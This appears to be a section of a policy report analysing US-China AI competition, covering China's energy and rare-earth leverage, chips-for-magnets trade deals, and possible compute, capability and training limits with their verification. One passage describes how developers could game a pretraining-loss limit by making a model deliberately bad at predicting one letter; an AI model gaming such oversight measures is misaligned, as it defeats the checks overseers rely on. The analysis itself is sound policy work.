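China has far more electricity than the United States. In 2025 it used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours, over twice as much, and added roughly ten times as much generating capacity. The capacity figure somewhat overstates China's lead, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, point out that since 2011 China has added as much capacity as the whole American grid has. American data centers often have to wait for power. In 2024 Dominion, the utility that serves the large cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, warned that a big new site might wait up to seven years for a connection.

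China also leads in manufacturing. It accounts for about 28 percent of the world's factory output by value and the United States for about 17 percent. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States.

China's lead is largest in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers need some of them for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The leading American producer, MP Materials, expected to make 1,000 tons of magnets a year by the end of 2025, while China made 138,000 tons in 2018, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China also controls exports of gallium and germanium, which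 chipmakers use.

Talent is harder to assign to one country. Of the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, according to MacroPolo, an American think tank. But 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Many researchers educated in China were therefore adding to the American lead, though more may have stayed in China since then.

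### Using power in place of chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system from 2025, shows how electricity can make up for weaker chips. It links 384 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, while its closest American rival at the time, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, had 72 chips. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

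| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Power draw, kilowatts | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Petaflops per chip | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Petaflops per kilowatt | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Huawei's system is more powerful overall, but it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. Patel and colleagues estimate 2.5 times.

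Suppose an American company has a data center with 100 megawatts for its computers. It can run about 690 of the Nvidia systems, which together contain 50,000 chips and deliver 124,000 petaflops. To match that, a Chinese company would need about 414 Huawei clusters, which together contain 159,000 chips and draw 231 megawatts.

The extra 131 megawatts would cost about $64 million a year, based on about 1.15 million megawatt-hours at $56 each, which Tom's Hardware gives as the 2025 price in some Chinese regions. That is only about 3 percent of the $2 billion that the 50,000 Nvidia chips would cost at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. Whether a grid can deliver another 131 megawatts soon matters more, and in China it usually can.

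### When the chips run out

More electricity helps only if there are chips waiting to use it:

usable computing power = the smaller of (chips × computing power per chip) and (electricity × computing power per unit of electricity)

Patel and colleagues conclude that China is constrained by its supply of silicon, not power. They estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had supplied enough silicon for about 1.05 million Ascend 910C chips across 2024 and 2025. If Huawei put all of them into CloudMatrix clusters, they would deliver about 820,000 petaflops, as much as 330,000 of the Nvidia chips. They would draw 1.5 gigawatts, just over 0.1% of China's average electricity use. China could easily supply ten times as much power, but the extra power would be no use without more chips.

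Even the Huawei chips depended heavily on foreign suppliers. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got around American sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. It had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung in South Korea, enough for 1.6 million of the chips. In April 2025 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still a year away from producing such memory in any volume. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was expanding, but too many of its chips were defective. These figures are 20 months old, but chips still appear to be the bottleneck, since the estimate that Anthropic cited for 2026 has Huawei producing 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

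Huawei's approach also needs more chips as Nvidia improves. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) reported that Nvidia's next system delivered 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the GB200 when running a DeepSeek model. If that gain held for other work, Huawei's 2025 cluster would need about 12 times as much electricity as the new Nvidia system for the same computing.

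Huawei also has a new system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. TrendForce cites its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that the company might not match Nvidia chip for chip but aimed to surpass it with clusters. According to Tom's Hardware, the Atlas contains 8,192 chips and delivers about 16,000 petaflops in a low-precision number format suited to running models. Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) gives 3,600 petaflops for one 72-chip rack of Nvidia's new system. About 320 Nvidia chips would therefore match the Atlas, a ratio of about 26 Huawei chips to each Nvidia chip. The ratio for the older systems was about three to one. Part of the increase comes from the number format, and these are the makers' peak figures, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, China is short of chips, which makes it hard to compensate by using more of them.

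The United States has the opposite problem, with companies owning chips they can't yet power. Epoch AI's ratio of seven to one compares the chips each country has received, not the chips it is running. If, for illustration, a fifth of the American chips were waiting for electricity, the ratio of running chips would be 5.6 to one. Even a serious power shortage would leave the United States well ahead. A negotiator also couldn't treat China's grid as a separate strength that offsets American chips. That would count the grid twice, because the number of Chinese chips running already reflects its contribution.

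Talent is a better substitute for chips. If Chinese researchers found a way to train models with half as much computing power, that would have the same effect as doubling China's supply of chips. Such advantages tend to be brief, because researchers publish, change employers and study one another's models. Factories could help China get more economic or military use out of a slightly weaker model, for instance by putting it into more robots, but they wouldn't make the model better.

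### Chips for rare earths

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, in response to President Trump's tariffs. The same month, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, but CSIS estimates that by June China had approved only about a quarter of the license applications. By then, a shortage of rare earths had closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

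CSIS's *London Calling* describes China's own frustration with new American guidance that restricted the use of Huawei's chips, even inside China. Washington then restricted sales of jet engines, ethane and chip-design software, and said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students.

Negotiators settled most of this in London in June. China agreed to resume supplying rare earths and magnets, and the United States agreed to keep admitting Chinese students, so talent was part of the bargain. In early July, Washington lifted the curbs on chip-design software and ethane (The Standard's *As trade war truce with China holds US lifts curbs*).

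In mid-July Nvidia then announced that it expected to resume sales of the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail (2025)). A week later he said that the United States had offered to lift its control on the chip if China loosened its restrictions on magnets (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). Scott Bessent called the control "a negotiating chip", although in June he had told Congress that the deal was not a quid pro quo (Export Compliance Daily).

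Rare earths were probably not the only reason for the reversal. According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick also wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and he dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. But two cabinet members described the reversal as a trade, and it is reasonable to believe them.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked why, after three months, the administration was removing a control it had justified on national security grounds. The question matters for using chip controls in arms control, because a government that trades a security measure for magnets has shown its rival that the measure can be traded for concessions unrelated to AI safety.

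### The Busan truce

The United States and China resumed tightening export controls that autumn. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths.

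Trump and Xi Jinping suspended both measures for a year when they met in Busan at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also lists general licenses that China would issue for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House called these licenses the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. China would also drop its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 12 million tons of soybeans that year, and the United States would cut its tariffs by ten percentage points.

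That was too optimistic. Global Rift reports that the licensing system of April 2025 remains in force. It covers dysprosium and terbium, which makers of high-performance magnets need. A Chinese ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military also remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In November 2026 the two governments extended the suspensions, but only for two months. The main measures at the beginning of December were as follows.

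| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licensing of seven other rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
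| American controls on advanced chips | In force, with licenses possible up to the H200 |

The dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The same truce covers tariffs, and AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that the two sides have proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but not finalized them. Trump and Xi will probably have to decide what happens next when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

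The Geneva truce broke down within weeks, while the Busan truce has lasted more than a year. It even survived the American curbs of 16 November 2026 on rented chips, and China still extended its suspension of the gallium ban eight days later. But neither government has repealed the rules it suspended. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned in September that the Chinese controls would return automatically if the truce ran out, and could halt production of everything from smartphones to fighter jets.

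The Busan deal and the trades before it restored access to goods and eased pressure on both economies. They did not cap the number of chips in either country, the size of a training run or the abilities of a model. The H20 deal instead offered more computing power to China, which trails in AI. Divyansh Kaushik, an adviser on AI policy, told Reuters that a million H20s could "significantly narrow, if not overtake" the American lead. Such a trade might bring the two countries closer to parity, but it would do so by helping China build more.

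### Could such a trade support a limit?

The best argument for linking minerals to an AI agreement is that the link would help enforce the agreement. McGuire's plan leaves a weaker China with little power to punish American cheating, but with this link, China could stop shipping rare-earth magnets if American companies exceeded an agreed ceiling. The threat is believable because in 2025 Washington dropped a chip control about three months after it lost reliable access to rare earths.

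China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, draws on the political scientist William Norris to argue that economic pressure works only when the country applying it needs the trade less than its target does, the target can't buy the goods elsewhere, and the demand is small enough for the target to concede. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls against China met none of these conditions. China's pressure in 2025 seems to have met all three, at least for a few months. American factories needed the magnets urgently and had almost no other supplier, and China regained access to a chip that American officials considered second-rate.

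A ceiling on the best American models would be a much larger demand, and the threat of a magnet shortage might not be enough to secure it. Likewise, an American offer of chips might not be enough to persuade China to stay in second place. Pressure from minerals might therefore be better at holding Washington to a limit it had already accepted than at making it accept one.

SALT is an imperfect precedent for this kind of bargain. Its negotiators weighed only parts of nuclear forces against each other, so each government could judge a deal by whether it could still destroy the other in retaliation. There is no similar test for weighing magnets against AI models. A magnet doesn't defend a country against a better hacking model, and if both countries get the inputs they lack, both can build faster. An exchange of inputs becomes arms control only if one country provides an input in return for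 a limit on AI.

The value of the inputs also changes quickly. Nvidia increased the performance per megawatt of its systems more than fivefold from one to the next. A negotiator who calculated in 2025 how many American chips a given amount of Chinese electricity was worth would have had to redo the calculation in 2026.

Both governments are also trying to reduce their dependence on each other. The Pentagon wants an American supply chain for magnets, from mine to factory, that can meet all its needs by 2027, and CSIS expects Australia to triple its output of rare earths between 2025 and 2027. China is developing its own chips. Bessent told CNBC in November that the United States did not want to decouple from China, saying "We just need to de-risk" (AsiaOne). As each country becomes less dependent on the other, it can more safely break a bargain. But the gap between 1,000 and 138,000 tons of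 magnets won't close in a year or two. If the most dangerous period in AI comes soon, as Dario Amodei expects, China's leverage could last longer than that period.

The last objection is that a restored supply can be cut again. Rebuilding the launchers dismantled under SALT I would have taken years and been visible from space, but an official can stop issuing export licenses in an afternoon. That speed is useful in a punishment, but it makes a supply of minerals a poor substitute for a lasting reduction. I worry more about how China slowed its licenses after the Geneva truce without formally leaving the deal. In an AI agreement, Washington would struggle to tell a punishment from a bureaucratic delay, and China could use delays to press for something unrelated.

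Few people have proposed anything like this. The Trump administration traded chips for minerals, but not for limits on AI. In 2024 Chinese diplomats wanted chip controls lifted before they would discuss AI safety, which tied chips to talks but not to limits on AI. Goldstein and Salib come closest, proposing that the US threaten tighter chip controls unless China agrees to pace AI development.

Other writers would rather keep trade and safety apart. The China Focus essay proposes a channel for reporting incidents and common tests for dangerous abilities, because it says both countries share those risks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* counts the loss of Chinese minerals among the harms of American chip controls and argues that the controls will prevent an international agreement on AI safety. The talks and understandings of 2026 weaken that last claim a little.

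Neither government has publicly offered to count China's electricity, factories or minerals against American chips when setting a ceiling. The idea is an inference from SALT, and a poor one for electricity. Using minerals to enforce an agreement is more plausible, but that is also an inference, because China has so far used them to win concessions on trade and chips.

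## What forms could a limit between unequal AI powers take?

The United States and China could limit how much computing power each has, what their models can do, or how developers train them. Any division of computing power either preserves the leader's advantage or reduces it, so one side usually has a reason to refuse. A limit on model capabilities can be the same for both countries, but the leader reaches it first. Neither government has publicly proposed numbers for any of these limits.

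### Dividing up computing power

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute (the processing power of its AI chips) and the laggard has 20. The real gap is probably wider, but these numbers show what each kind of limit would do.

| Limit | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | Laggard |
| Both cut by 30 percent | 70 | 14 | 5 to 1 | Laggard |
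| Equal ceiling at 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 1 to 1 | Leader |
| Equal ceiling at 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | Leader |
| Fixed 5:3 ratio | 100 | Up to 60 | 5 to 3 | Possibly either |

The freeze would hold the laggard at a sixth of the total. It could also lengthen the laggard's delay in matching the leader's models. The earlier formula for the lead, written for any growth rate, shows by how much:

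lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in useful compute)

With the tenfold yearly growth assumed earlier, a ratio of 5 to 1 gives a lag of about eight months. If nobody adds chips, and useful compute grows only fourfold a year through better methods, the lag is 14 months. The laggard would be no further behind in ability, but it would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

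Equal percentage cuts have the same problem as the freeze. They might also leave the laggard too weak to compete at all, for example if training a good model took at least 15 units.

An equal ceiling at 100 stops only the leader. If the laggard's supply grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would catch up in about 21 months. The leader might agree if export controls kept the laggard from ever reaching 100, but then the laggard would have little reason to sign. A ceiling of 300 would let both grow, much as the Vladivostok ceiling let the United States build more launchers than it planned. If both grew at the same rate of 2.5 times per year, the leader would reach the ceiling in 14 months and the laggard in three years.

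An equal ceiling of 20 units would require a leader with 100 to shut down four fifths of its chips, including many that serve customers. It would also make cheating more dangerous, because five hidden units would add a quarter to the permitted 20.

The 5:3 ratio, borrowed from the naval treaty of 1922, lets the laggard triple its compute while the leader stays ahead. The leader might refuse to give up so much of its advantage, and the laggard might reject permanent inferiority, as Japan eventually did.

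The earlier freeze illustration, in which each country loses 10 points out of 100 by racing, gives a rough idea of when these limits could work. If strength depends only on compute, both countries accept the freeze when they expect the laggard to finish a race with about 7 to 27 percent of the total, the 5:3 ratio when they expect 28 to 48 percent, and an equal split when they expect 40 to 60 percent. A negotiator therefore needs to know what each government expects to happen without an agreement, which today's ratio doesn't show.

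### Limits on what models can do

A capability threshold bars developers from training or releasing a model with some dangerous ability until they meet a condition, such as better safeguards. Suppose the laggard is six months behind and the threshold is just above the leader's best model. The leader must stop today, while the laggard can work for six more months and catch up. For the leader, this is much like the equal ceiling at 100. If the threshold is instead a year ahead of the leader's best model, both countries have time to prepare, and the leader gives up nothing at first.

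Thresholds of this kind are hard to apply before training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Testing a finished model can stop its release, but by then the developer can use it privately and a spy can steal it.

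The China Books Review essay *Before parity* describes a "defensive catch-up period", a pause after a large advance that would give others time to repair their defenses, but doesn't say how long it should last. If the leader held back a model for three months and the laggard was six months behind, the lag between their public releases would shrink to three months. The leader's real lead would not change, because it could still use the model itself, and Beijing would have to trust it not to use the model for attacks during the pause.

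Governments can also restrict how they use AI without restricting its development, as the November 2026 understanding on military AI does. Scher and colleagues suggest a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Such a promise leaves the 100 units and the 20 units unchanged, so the size of the gap is less of an obstacle. But a government could break the promise in minutes, and the victim might not know who was responsible.

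### A ban on large training runs

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed proposal for a common limit. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction and want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Their main limits count the operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
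| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

The ban would have covered many models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is a precedent for this kind of common limit.

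The draft treats the two powers as equals. They would be the only founding members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before anyone in any member country began a training run that needed permission. Each power would also use its own intelligence services to check compliance.

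Equal treatment is easier here because the limit is so low. Suppose the leader trains its best models with 100 times as many operations as the ban allows, and the laggard with 20 times as many. The leader must cut its largest runs by 99 percent and the laggard by 95 percent. These cuts are proportionally similar despite the fivefold gap, but both governments would have to consider the danger enormous to accept them.

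Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but it might preserve more of that lead than they suggest. Countries could keep running their existing models, so the United States would keep its better ones, and limits on new and further training would make it hard for China to match them. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, the other way China might catch up. Beijing could reasonably see the agreement as a freeze with the same rules for both countries.

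The leader could also break the agreement faster. If each unit in the example is 1,000 H100 chips, the leader has 100,000 chips and the laggard 20,000. At a speed that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the leader could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, while the laggard would need 58. The laggard would therefore have less time than the leader to react to cheating and would be less able to respond in kind.

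Inspections might not solve this problem. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, but the council must approve each one by consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, switches that let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but the draft doesn't include it. The draft does authorize members to use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force in response to an attempt to build superintelligence, which would be very dangerous against a nuclear power.

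### Side payments and short terms

A country that dislikes a limit may accept it in exchange for something. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked them, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. For China, this would reverse much of American export control policy. China could go well beyond 20 units of compute, but it would have to use the extra chips mainly to run models. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, so the United States could sell China chips and still stop it from buying the machines to make its own.

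The leader could also keep its chips and let the laggard use some of them. If it reserved 20 of its 100 units for the laggard's hospitals and companies, the laggard would have 40 units to use and the leader 80. The leader would still own five times as many units as the laggard, and could cut off access if it caught the laggard cheating. China might not value such an offer highly, since it wants to depend less on American technology.

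Testing Chinese companies' software with Mythos, an idea from the China Books Review essay, would be a smaller concession in return for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would control the model throughout, and the companies' use of it would be capped. The testing would help the companies defend themselves without narrowing the gap much, but they would have to show their code to an American company.

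A short term can make an unequal limit more acceptable, as the five-year term of SALT I did. But at 2.5 times a year, AI compute grows almost a hundredfold in five years, so a freeze that long might seem permanent to a laggard that hoped to catch up in two. A one-year freeze would set it back less, but companies could spend the year designing their next models and ordering chips for delivery when the freeze ended.

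Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no expiry date and a review every three years. A country could leave on a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the training limits immediately. After 30 days the change would need the council's approval, so either the United States or China could end it by withholding support.

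### Choosing what to count

A limit needs a unit that both sides agree to count. Each side must be able to observe the other's units, and the unit must track the danger or advantage that the agreement is about and keep doing so as methods improve. The launchers counted under SALT met the first of these three conditions better than the other two. Every candidate unit for AI falls short on at least one.

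| Unit | Can the other side see it? | Does it track what matters? | Does it stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Yes, at large sites | Partly | Not if training becomes more efficient |
| Operations per training run | Only with inspectors | Less well than it used to | Only if the limit keeps falling |
| Pretraining loss | Only with access to the model | It misses later training | Partly |
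| Scores on capability tests | Only with access to the model | Most directly | Only with new, harder tests |
| Compute spent on research | Only with audited records | It measures effort, not results | Partly |

A limit on training operations is easy to define, but developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. This is why they also want to restrict research, which is much harder to police than chips. backslashN thinks the modest training runs behind most Claude models of 2026 are bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed.

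In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The plan was meant for companies, but governments could adopt it.

A limit on loss would first require labs to measure loss in the same way. Models predict text one small piece, or token, at a time. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one lab uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses two, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A minimum allowed loss of 0.7 per token would stop the second lab but not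 the first. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the United States and China would still have to agree on which text to test models on and in which language.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a very capable model could do without the letter Z, so a developer could make its model bad at predicting that letter. This would raise the loss and leave the model nearly as useful. They think a limit on loss would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI. Lorica reports Anthropic's further concerns that labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

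*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of compute a company spends on making AI more capable. In its example, this share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and the company uses most of the rest to serve customers. If both countries did this, the leader's research compute would fall from 66 units to 20 and the laggard's from about 13 to 4. The ratio would still be 5 to 1, so the laggard would have the same objection as to a freeze.

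An equal ceiling on research compute might be easier to agree on. With a ceiling of 13 units, the laggard could continue its present research, while the leader would have to cut its research compute by four fifths. The leader would keep all its chips and its income from customers, so it would lose much less than under an equal ceiling on chips. But it would give up most of its advantage in research, and each country would have to trust the other's records.

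Dean and Larsen think their basic method of checking those records is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the leader could hide 6 units of research, which is almost half of a 13-unit ceiling and more than the laggard's whole allowance under the 20 percent rule.

### What governments can verify today

Governments can probably find the largest data centers without anyone's permission. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million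 H100s into China, so an inventory of China's chips might start with a large error.

Seeing a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that let a site run models but not train them. Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable, because much of it consists of running the model and learning from the results. For now, robust checks would probably require inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues expect that developing secure monitoring built into chips will take another two to five years.

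Checking that existing models aren't doing forbidden work is harder still. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less, because models at the time didn't obviously seem able to advance AI much. That has changed; Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI systems had begun to automate more of their own development. A country could obey a ban on large training runs while using its existing models to look for ways to train better ones with fewer operations.

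Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. This could show whether outside monitoring works inside a lab, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing, with governments and companies involved.
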